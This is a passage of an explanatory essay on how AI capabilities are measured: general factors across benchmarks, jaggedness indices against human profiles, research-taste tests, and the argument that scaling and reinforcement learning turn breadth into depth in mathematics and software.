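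Krakauer corrected for this, using 19 models with scores on each of five benchmarks, which cover exam questions in many subjects (MMLU), school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), short programming tasks (HumanEval) and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond). Before the correction, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. The share fell to 77%, but all ten pairs of benchmarks were still positively correlated, so a model that is unusually good at arithmetic for its release date also tends to be unusually good at science.

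Models also differ in size, which affects many abilities at once. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks, including detecting sarcasm and working through logical expressions. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score predicted by parameter count. If all the correlations were equal, this would reduce the first component's share of the variance from about 66% to about 51%, which is within the human range.

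Kearns argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies largely reflected model size. But the remaining correlation of 0.48 is substantial. It may come from a shared ability, or from something else that raises all scores, such as more and better training data.

### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer also looked for changes in the general factor over time. The full data set covers 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, but 58% of the possible scores are missing. The comparison between periods therefore uses only four benchmarks (the five above except GPQA Diamond) and the 22 models with scores on all four.

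| Period | Models | Variance in the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

In Krakauer's interpretation, scores rose together while every developer was building larger models of much the same kind. Developers then began to specialize, and the general factor weakened further when reasoning models arrived in September 2024. A second component appeared to separate models good at long chains of reasoning from models good at recalling facts.

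The 64% figure is very weak evidence because it comes from only four models. Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores to see what chance alone could produce. With seven models, about one shuffle in twenty gave a first component of 64% or more, and chance would produce such figures more easily with four. The evidence for the earlier fall from 92% to 80% is better, although seven or eight models are still few. Reasoning models can't have caused that fall, because it happened before they appeared.

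Part of the earlier fall in correlations may also come from the benchmarks. Average scores on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% between those two periods. As models approach the maximum score on a test, the differences between their scores shrink, and random error makes up more of those differences. The correlations can then fall even if the underlying abilities are as closely linked as before.

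Krakauer also argues that models are specializing, gaining some abilities at the expense of others. After the first component was removed, 7 of the 10 correlations between the five benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. But the method would produce negative correlations even if models were not specializing. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights, so removing the first component is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average from its five scores. The remainders must add up to roughly zero, so a model above its own average on some benchmarks has to be below it on others. With five benchmarks, this alone gives an average correlation of about −0.25.

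The positive correlations that remain are more informative. Competition mathematics correlated with graduate science, and school arithmetic with programming. This suggests some grouping of abilities below the general factor, as in people, but doesn't show that getting better at one group makes a model worse at the other. The data stop in December 2025, so they can't show what has happened to the general factor since.

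### One ability or many separate investments

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs its own work, but developers do all of that work because their customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look almost the same in both worlds.

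In a deep world, training on tasks a computer can check should also improve abilities nobody knows how to check, whereas in a contingent world developers would have to improve each ability separately, and any they neglected would stay weak.

Epoch found a little evidence for the contingent world in a smaller second component, which was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at long practical tasks on a computer but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, so Epoch named the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on making Claude good at programming and similar work, which hadn't made it exceptional at mathematics. Ho and colleagues similarly found that Claude models did better than expected from their overall capability on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involved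 images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

Claude is no longer weak at advanced mathematics, since it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, as Zvi notes in *AI #196*. But the improvement could have come either from general progress or from deliberate training in mathematics. A task that developers hadn't trained for would be a more useful test, and robot control may come close. According to Anthropic's announcement, which *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes, Claude Fable 5.2 beat most systems built specifically for robots on a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot. This result and the model's success on robot tasks outside its explicit training favour general progress as the explanation, although the model may have learned from related material, such as code and descriptions of robots.

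The correlations also depend on which benchmarks researchers choose. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that people design and use benchmarks to tell current models apart. A test on which every model scores zero reveals no differences between them, so it adds nothing to a general factor. The correlations therefore describe the abilities that researchers have found useful to test, and may not hold for others, such as calming an upset child.

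### Measuring the distance from the human profile

Even a very strong general factor among models wouldn't mean that they resemble people. Ten models could all be much better at mathematics than at reading diagrams. If they ranked in the same order on both, a single factor would account for nearly all the differences between them, yet none would have a human profile. To measure jaggedness, we have to compare the models with people.

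Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose an index for this. For each task, they calculate how far the model is above or below people:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

A z-score of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation above the human average. To stop a single extreme result from dominating, they replace any value above 3 with 3, and any value below −3 with −3. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the model's z-scores across all N tasks:

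J = √[ Σ (z − average z)² / N ]

J is 0 for a model that is equally far above people on every task, or equally far below them on every task. It therefore measures convergence in profile separately from convergence in level. Its maximum is 3, for a model at the upper limit on half the tasks and the lower limit on the other half.

Morris and colleagues give an example with two of Google's models, using the AIME mathematics competition and the ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles. People average 6.24 out of 15 on AIME (standard deviation 3.5) and 64.2% on the puzzles (standard deviation 22.8 points).

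| Model | AIME score | z | Puzzle score | z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, J is half the gap between the two z-scores. The gap shrank because the newer model improved much more on the puzzles than on mathematics, where it had little room to improve. On these two tasks, the newer model is more capable and closer to the human profile.

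Morris and colleagues present these numbers only to illustrate the method, and they aren't evidence of a general trend. Adding a third task could reverse the result. For example, if both models were two standard deviations below people at following a conversation in a noisy room, Gemini 2.5 Pro's index would be 1.70 and Gemini 3 Pro's would be 1.76, making the newer model slightly more jagged.

The maximum scores also limit the index. A model with perfect scores on both tests would have an index of 0.47, no matter how uneven its abilities were beyond what the tests can measure. As models approach perfect scores, they will look smoother on this pair of tests whether or not their real profile is becoming more human.

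The two tasks also use different groups of people for comparison. AIME is for students who are very good at mathematics, while the puzzle figures come from a broader sample. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, and their indices would rise to about 2.0 and 1.3.

In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) try to solve this problem by comparing AI with the world's population. They collected human results on school and reasoning tests, then used language models to estimate how many people worldwide would get each question right, allowing for differences in age, education and health. They used these estimates to calibrate difficulty scales for 18 kinds of ability and knowledge.

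On each scale, the share of people who succeed falls by a constant factor with each level, about 5 for knowledge and 17 for attention. About 1 person in 130 therefore reaches level 3 in knowledge, compared with 1 in 4,900 in attention. A model at level 3 on both would have equal scores on the original scales, but its attention would be much more exceptional by human standards. After calibration, Romero and colleagues found that current AI is further ahead in knowledge than in other abilities, relative to people.

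The estimates are more accurate for some tests than for others. To check them, the researchers gave the language models results from one group, such as younger people, and asked the models to predict the full sample's results. The predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on one set of reasoning tests, but by 12 to 16 points on an international school test.

### Models and people on four axes

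People and models are hard to rank together on a single capability index. Most people solve nearly all the abstract puzzles but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite, and a single number per test-taker can't account for both results.

A September 2026 version of Epoch's index therefore rates each model on four abilities instead of one, and uses the scores to work out how much each benchmark depends on each ability. It also includes nine levels of human test-taker, from the average person through the "skilled generalist" to committees of experts.

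| Axis | Typical tests | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles, such as ARC-AGI | Above the average person, about level with the skilled generalist, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate science questions, FrontierMath | Above every human level |
| Agentic capabilities | Software projects, freelance jobs | About level with the skilled generalist |
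| Older question answering | Tests of reading and common sense | Unknown, since nobody has run the most typical tests on recent models |

The best model scored 95% on GPQA Diamond, a science test on which experts scored 81% and skilled generalists scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing. The models' advantage on such tests comes largely from knowing something about every field, whereas a chemist can't also be an expert in physics and biology. These scores don't show that the models are better than scientists at doing research.

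The ranking on fluid intelligence is out of date. The researchers completed it at the end of August, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, so the index can't show whether experts are still ahead in December. The researchers projected that models would match domain experts by spring 2027 and the best human performers by mid-2028.

The data are also very sparse. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six. Repeated runs of the analysis on the scores alone produced different axes, so the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists on every axis and that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. The index is poor evidence on whether abilities rise together, because the second assumption partly implies that they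 do.

Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs gave a different result, in which the best models were still below the average person in fluid intelligence but would soon pass every human level on agentic tasks. Both results fit the scores equally well. Better human data would help most with agentic tasks, where the human levels depend on only a few measurements.

### Large gaps between neighbouring abilities

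Broad axes can hide large differences between skills that seem closely related. We would expect a person who is very good at designing experiments to be fairly good at recognizing a promising research proposal. Two tests from 2026 suggest that this doesn't hold for AI.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments. It used eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model. The tested model chose an experiment, and a separate coding model ran it and reported the results. The tested model then chose the next experiment, and this continued until it had used 40 hours on one graphics processor or five days had passed. The coding model was the same for every model tested, so differences in programming skill couldn't affect the comparison.

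The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, gave them the same coding model and limits, and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as that standard, so it typically needed about 10 hours to reach a result that would take the expert 23. The estimate is uncertain, but the whole 95% confidence interval, 1.15 to 4.37, is above the human standard. The model's runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'.

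Models' efficiency, meaning how soon they reach a good result, has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But the quality of their final results, measured relative to the experts, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration.

TASTE, a test by researchers at Anthropic, measures how well models judge research before anybody has done it. For each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, the model has to pick the one that experienced researchers preferred. The researchers estimate that another human expert would agree with these choices 77% of the time. In August the best model agreed 60% of the time, which was barely distinguishable from chance, because guessing on 92 pairs would usually give between 40% and 60%. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance and two other new models scored close to chance (*GPT-6.2 Astra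 scores below chance on TASTE*).

The two tests differ in more than the skill they measure. TasteVal scores actual results, while TASTE scores agreement with experts, who might be wrong about which proposal would work. TasteVal also gives the model quick, clear feedback after every experiment and TASTE gives none, so part of the gap may reflect how much models depend on feedback. That would fit developers' reliance on checkable tasks in reinforcement learning.

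A similar weakness appears outside AI research. When researchers asked eleven leading models to sort ideas for management studies into four levels of quality, the models were right 31% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing. But language models did much better after more training on journals' past decisions about which papers to publish. The weakness could therefore be corrected, but this took specific training, as Epoch's contingent explanation would predict.

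Newer models have fewer of the obvious gaps that once made it easy to show that AI abilities are uneven, or "jagged". Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release and described the results in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). He defined AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. This definition excludes physical work, dealing with other people and most complete jobs.

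Mollick asked the model to make the most impressive thing it could for his readers, and from that single request it produced a video with a twist ending he found creative and clever. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* lists his other tests, which included hacking hardware, starting a profitable business and doing original academic research. He concluded that the model was "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", because it still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Simple errors and invented facts were no longer the main problem, which made the remaining gaps harder to describe. This was one person's judgement, and no human expert did the same tasks for comparison.

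Anthropic's tests of the same underlying model, which it also sells with fewer restrictions as Mythos 5.2, show such a gap. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* describes an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult scientific problems. In one task, on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in the 16 hours available without it. The model was very good at reviewing the literature and analysing data, but it overestimated how new its ideas were when they differed only slightly from existing work, and it misjudged which technical details mattered. Graders thought the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

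## The argument that scaling turns breadth into depth

Claude Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing the literature on bacterial viruses but poor at judging which technical details mattered. Many researchers expect gaps like this one to close as developers keep scaling. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. To predict varied text well, a model needs internal machinery that many different tasks share.
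2. Shared machinery also helps with tasks that the model never practised.
3. More parameters, data and computation produce better prediction.
4. So scaling builds up the shared machinery, and the model can handle harder and harder tasks in every field.

The conclusion follows only if models struggle with hard tasks because they lack shared machinery, an assumption supporters rarely state. The models may lack something else, such as practice at the task. A surgeon's skill depends partly on years of handling tissue, and better general reasoning wouldn't replace those years.

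### Where the argument comes from

The historical part of the argument comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, saw a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helps at first and is satisfying to them. Progress then stalls, and eventually somebody overtakes them with a simpler method that uses search or learning to take better advantage of growing computing power.

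In chess, a program that relied on massive search beat Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn from images replaced programs that looked for edges and simple solid shapes.

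Sutton's examples support scaling as a way to get better at a given task, but they don't show that getting better at one task improves performance at another. A program that searches chess moves faster is no better at recognizing speech. Sutton also wanted systems that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". Language models only partly meet that goal, because they first learn from what people have already written.

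The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen made the larger claim in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay about GPT-3, the language model OpenAI announced in May 2020. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, although nobody had designed it to do so. Gwern's strong scaling hypothesis holds that researchers only need an architecture that keeps improving with size. If they train ever larger versions of it on varied data, sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on all of that data. In the weak version, which Gwern attributed to DeepMind at the time, scale matters a great deal, but researchers still have to invent the parts of a mind one by one.

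### Why better prediction might need shared machinery

The case for the first premise is easiest to see in arithmetic. A network can memorize a few thousand sums more easily than it can learn to add, so it may do that early in training. But there are 81 million ways to add two four-digit numbers, and no network has room for every sum that its training text might contain. After enough examples, the easiest way to predict the answers is to use a general procedure for addition. Gwern argues that the same pressure applies to logic, physical common sense and the motives of characters in a story.

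These abilities lower the average loss only slightly. Take the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that hasn't learned how names relate to pronouns has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds one bit to its loss. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, that is about 0.014 bits per character, though a reader would notice the wrong pronoun at once. Gwern concludes that the last small reductions in loss are the most valuable, because by then the model has learned everything easy and can improve only by understanding more.

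*The Scaling Hypothesis* also lists reasons why this might fail in practice. The necessary text might not exist, or the model might keep absorbing more facts without ever learning to reason. The forum post *larger language models may disappoint you* similarly predicted that larger models' abstract reasoning would remain weak compared with their other abilities and would achieve little. The mathematics of 2026 contradicts the prediction that it would achieve little, but the post was about bigger language models alone, and the models that prove theorems have also had extensive reinforcement learning.

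### How skills could accumulate

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Eric Michaud and colleagues, 2023) proposes a mechanism in which a model's ability consists of many separate skills, each of which the model either has or lacks. Some skills, such as closing a quotation mark, help with a large share of predictions, while others, such as naming the ligaments of the knee, help with very few. Training favours whatever reduces the loss most, so a model acquires skills roughly in order of usefulness.

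Suppose that skill number k on the list helps with a share of predictions proportional to 1/k^(1+a). A model that has learned the first n skills still makes errors wherever it needs the others. Adding up their shares gives, approximately,

remaining loss ∝ 1/n^a

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills learned, n, grows in proportion to the size of the model, which gives the A/N^a term of the scaling law. With a = 0.3, a model with ten times the parameters learns ten times as many skills, and the remaining loss halves. Ten times the data yields only about six times as many skills, because a model needs some minimum number of examples to learn a skill, and rarer skills appear less often.

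The theory explains how a smooth loss curve can hide many small jumps. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on a set of puzzles, some far more frequent than others. The networks learned each puzzle rather suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly. The researchers also sorted a small language model's predictions into groups that seemed to rely on the same skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. Group sizes fell off roughly as the theory requires, though the researchers considered this result tentative.

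In this theory, depth consists of the skills that training data requires least often. A model learns the basics of contract law early and Finnish patent law late, and it never learns a skill that its training data doesn't require.

Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal reached a more hopeful result in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023). Most passages of text require several skills at once. A joke about a court case, for example, may require knowledge of law, a grasp of irony and a sense of what the reader already knows. Arora and Goyal assume that text combines skills more or less at random, take the scaling law as given, and derive that each time the excess loss halves, a model can combine twice as many skills with the same rate of success.

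A simplified calculation shows why. If a model fails at each skill 2% of the time, independently, it has an 82% chance (0.98^10) of completing a task that needs ten skills. If the failure rate halves to 1%, it has the same 82% chance (0.99^20) of completing a task that needs twenty.

This matters because the number of combinations grows so quickly. With 100 skills to choose from:

| Skills in the task | Possible combinations |
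|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 4,950 |
| 3 | 161,700 |
| 5 | about 75 million |
| 10 | about 17 trillion |

Even if each ten-skill combination took only ten tokens, one example of each would fill 170 trillion tokens, far more than the trillions in a typical training set. A model that can handle combinations picked at random must therefore be combining skills rather than recalling examples. Dingli Yu and colleagues tested this in 2023 with Skill-Mix, a benchmark in which a model must write a short text on a given topic using several randomly chosen skills, such as metaphor and a particular logical fallacy. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills at a time.

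At the current growth in computation, the theory suggests that models could combine twice as many skills every two years. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) estimates that effective computation grows about tenfold a year, the product of 1.5-fold growth in computation per dollar, 2.5-fold in spending on hardware and threefold in the efficiency of algorithms. Halving the excess loss, which would double the number of skills, takes roughly a hundred times as much computation, or two years at this pace. METR's time horizon doubles about seven times as fast. The number of skills in a task and the hours it takes are different quantities, but the gap suggests that better pretraining alone doesn't explain the recent gains in depth.

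### The old dispute over sudden abilities

Between 2022 and 2024, much of the debate about scaling concerned whether new abilities appear suddenly. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google collected dozens of examples of abilities they called emergent, meaning that larger models had them and smaller ones did not. On some arithmetic tasks, models scored near zero until they reached a certain size and then improved sharply.

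Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 80% of the time scores 11%. At 90% per token it scores 35%, and at 99% it scores 90%. The score seems to leap even though accuracy per token improves steadily. Many of the jumps disappear when researchers give credit for partly correct answers.

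Zhengxiao Du and colleagues then found in 2024 that on some tasks models perform at chance until their pretraining loss falls below a certain value, even when scored with a smooth metric. Michaud's theory allows for both findings, since single skills can appear suddenly while averages change slowly. The dispute now matters much less to the question of depth, because models can now prove theorems, whether they learned to do so suddenly or gradually. Neither account would have let anyone predict when that would happen.

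### A common core or a growing collection

Two views of what scaling builds underlie the argument, and they lead to different predictions. Either a model develops a common core of general reasoning and applies it to everything, or it accumulates separate skills until it has a very large collection. These views resemble Epoch AI's "deep" and "contingent" worlds.

| | Common core | Growing collection |
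|---|---|---|
| Heavy training in mathematics | Also improves planning, law and other reasoning | Improves mathematics and whatever happens to use the same skills |
| Fields that developers neglect | Improve anyway | Stay weak until somebody supplies data or training |
| Unfamiliar tasks | About as easy as familiar tasks of the same complexity | Harder the less they resemble the training data |
| Course of progress | Many fields advance together | Each skill arrives separately |

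Some supporters of a core also expect a threshold beyond which a system can invent its own concepts and build further ones on them, so that it can enter new fields without the training it previously needed for each one. We would expect a model that crossed this threshold to improve abruptly in almost every field. No such improvement appears in the data of 2026. Mathematical ability did rise abruptly, but at about the same time the newest models did no better than chance at picking the more promising of two research proposals. A threshold may still lie ahead, since its supporters don't say at what scale it should appear.

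Arora and Goyal's theory makes it harder to tell whether a model has a common core or many separate skills. A model with many separate skills and a general ability to combine them would seem to have a common core on any task made up of skills it already had. Its limits would show only when a task needed a skill it lacked.

The engineer Boris Kriuk defends a version of the collection picture. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, accepts that larger models can do more but argues that scale only turns narrow intelligence into "broader narrow intelligence". Kriuk names three things that a general system must do:

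- It must cover a wide variety of tasks, including some that nobody trained it for. Kriuk considers the success of scaling here "triumphant".
- It must adapt to a new task without people adjusting it. Kriuk thinks progress here is mixed, because people still choose the prompts, the training settings and the documents that a model consults.
- It must change its own structure to suit the problem. Scale has done almost nothing here, since a large language model remains a large language model even when a simple decision tree would work better.

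The requirement to change structure is too strict. A doctor can follow a decision tree without having a brain structured like one, and a language model can likewise write a decision-tree program and run it. The point about adaptation was stronger when people had to prepare a model for each new kind of task than it is now, when one model can make progress on hundreds of research problems, mostly from a single prompt each. But the people who build a model still choose what to train it on, and Kriuk is right that this work has grown along with the models. If each new field needs its own training tasks and ways to check answers, the generality belongs partly to the developers.

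### Whether training in mathematics improves other abilities

Reinforcement learning allows a fairly direct test of the second premise, because developers can train a model on mathematics alone and then see whether its other abilities change.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues first compared more than 20 openly available models tuned for reasoning, using tests of mathematics, science questions, planning, coding and following instructions. Most of the models that had become much better at mathematics had gained little elsewhere. This seems to support the view that the models have a collection of separate skills, but they differed in many ways besides their training in mathematics.

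The researchers therefore ran a controlled experiment in which they trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, only on mathematics questions. Some copies learned to imitate worked solutions, and others were trained by reinforcement learning. The copies trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other fields, while those trained by imitation often got worse. Imitation had shifted the model's internal representations far from where they started, but reinforcement learning had left them mostly intact. Whether mathematics transfers to other fields thus depends heavily on how the model learns it.

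In 2025, Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues assembled about 92,000 problems with checkable answers in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and table reading, and used reinforcement learning to train models on different parts of the set. The models improved easily at mathematics, code and science, even when the training problems came from another field. They improved much less at logic, simulation and table reading unless they were trained on those fields directly. The researchers think this is because pretraining text contains much more mathematics, code and science than it does of the other three. If they are right, reinforcement learning in one field mostly helps a model use knowledge it already has in another.

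Yang Yue and colleagues raised a more basic doubt in 2025, asking whether reinforcement learning creates any new ability at all. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. When a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of success within k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their untrained originals when k was 1. When k was large, the originals did better.

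For example, suppose a model solves problem A in 10% of its attempts and problem B in 5%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A 90% of the time and B never. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 7.5% to 45%. But with 100 attempts per problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only A. Training has made the model more reliable but less varied. Yue and colleagues concluded that the methods of the time mostly made a model better at finding solutions it could already reach.

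Later experiments found exceptions. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a small model for much longer than usual on mathematics, logic puzzles and several other kinds of task. It learned to solve some problems that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had. Lifan Yuan and colleagues used an artificial task so that they could control exactly what the model knew. They taught it simple operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct results when it applied two operations in a row. The model learned to combine pairs of operations it had not seen together, and to chain more than two. It could then do the same on a different task if it already knew that task's individual steps. Training the model to imitate correct answers to the same problems had none of these effects.

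Yuan's experiment supports the second premise better than the others, because what transferred was the ability to combine skills, as a common core would require. The transfer was limited, though, because the model had to know the separate skills beforehand. The models in all of these studies were far smaller than frontier models and trained with much less reinforcement learning, so the results are better evidence of mechanisms than of how far transfer goes in the best models.

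Yue's conclusion also matters less in practice than it seems. If a model would find a proof once in a million attempts, a thousand attempts give it a 0.1% chance. Training that raises the success rate to one in two only makes an existing solution easier to find, but it is in effect a new ability for a mathematician who needs the proof.

### Depth in mathematics and software

Mathematics now provides the best evidence of depth. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *New Math from OpenAI*. On 6 October 2026 it posted 722 manuscripts containing solutions to, or progress on, 372 of the problems (about 9%). Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the manuscripts came with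 code for checking the proofs by computer.

A count published in December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* by the LessWrong writer djbinder, suggests how important such results are. It ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results. That was more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four.

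Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This count doesn't support the suspicion that AI succeeds mainly by searching for counterexamples, which takes persistence more than understanding.

Within mathematics, then, breadth has become depth. One model made progress on hundreds of research problems, and people did little to adapt it to each one. A model that has read about every branch of the subject can combine results that no single mathematician knows, so breadth probably contributed directly to the depth. It is unclear whether the same would happen outside mathematics, because proofs are unusually easy to check. A developer can reward a model for each correct proof during training, and the model can test its own steps while it works.

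In software, METR's time horizons measure depth. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the horizon grew from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. By November, METR estimated that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours.

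The individual figures are uncertain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already solve some of the hardest tasks in the test. METR has since added harder ones. Still, the growth over several years, from 30 seconds to 27 hours, is more than 3,000-fold, which is too large to be due to such errors.

The horizon also depends on the success rate METR requires. Witkin points out that at 80% instead of 50%, the horizons are much shorter, though the trend rises at a similar rate. Witkin also notes, as METR acknowledges, that few of the tasks require careful use of a limited resource and few penalize mistakes. A programmer who breaks a test program can run it again, but a manager who insults an important customer may not get another chance. Naam finds that, at the 80% level, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete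 grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend implied.

Nearly all of this evidence, from the proofs to METR's tasks, comes from fields where answers can be checked reliably. So do most of the other achievements Genewein and colleagues list, such as translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks and finding almost a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. Tests can show whether the new program behaves like the old one, and a flaw is real if somebody can exploit it. The main exception is a system that proposes new uses for existing drugs, because its proposals can be checked only through slow experiments.

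There is less evidence from fields without such checkers, but some of it is positive. METR's November report found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score. The improvement could come from transfer from mathematics and code, as the second premise predicts, or from separate training that developers haven't described.

### The faster fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI's loss figures are a test of the whole argument because they measure prediction directly. Since February 2026, the loss on the company's own code has fallen about seven times as fast as before. Going from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the old rate, but takes about one year at the new rate.

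If these figures use the natural logarithm, a loss of 0.91 means that the model assigns the correct next token an average probability of 40%, using the geometric mean. This rises to 47% at a loss of 0.76 and 50% at 0.69, which is in the range where Jakub Pachocki expects further new abilities.

According to Pachocki's post for OpenAI, the company had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, and groundbreaking results began when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. This fits the argument, because the model that was better at predicting text also had much greater depth in mathematics. But Zvi doubts that the lower loss caused the jump, because nearly everything about these models improves over time. To settle this, OpenAI would have to give the same reinforcement learning to two models with different losses and compare their mathematics, and it hasn't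 published such an experiment.

It is also unclear how long the faster fall will last. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using computing power that had become available in the meantime. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. If gw is right, the loss has been catching up with an older trend, and its fall should slow again once it catches up. Zvi also reports that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model reached a loss of 0.819 on the same sample of code, close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

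Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that loss doesn't reflect what models gain from reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responds to Pachocki's proposal that companies use loss to agree on limits to development. He published Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time, and called loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

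The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives the figures behind this objection in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Kaplan compared models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. The table shows a similar pattern for OpenAI's models and includes the time horizons Lee gives for three of them.

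| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | – | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | – | 4 minutes |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | – |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 40 minutes |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | – |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | – |

The horizon grew eightfold from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, while the loss fell considerably. It then grew tenfold from GPT-4 to o1, even though the loss hardly changed. The comparison between GPT-4 and o1 is less exact because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4. But o1 is also far more capable than GPT-4o, which has the same loss. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower.

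Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and many took far fewer. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25, so most of these Claude models used less than five times as much computation. Their much greater depth must come largely from better methods and reinforcement learning.

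These figures weaken the original argument that better prediction is enough. They fit a revised version in which pretraining supplies broad knowledge and reinforcement learning teaches the model to combine it into long, reliable chains of reasoning. This version explains why models' abilities in mathematics and software have deepened so quickly. It predicts slower progress in fields where nobody can build a good checker, because progress there would have to come from better pretraining or from skills that carry over from mathematics and code.

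## Learning unfamiliar tasks: the ARC-AGI tests

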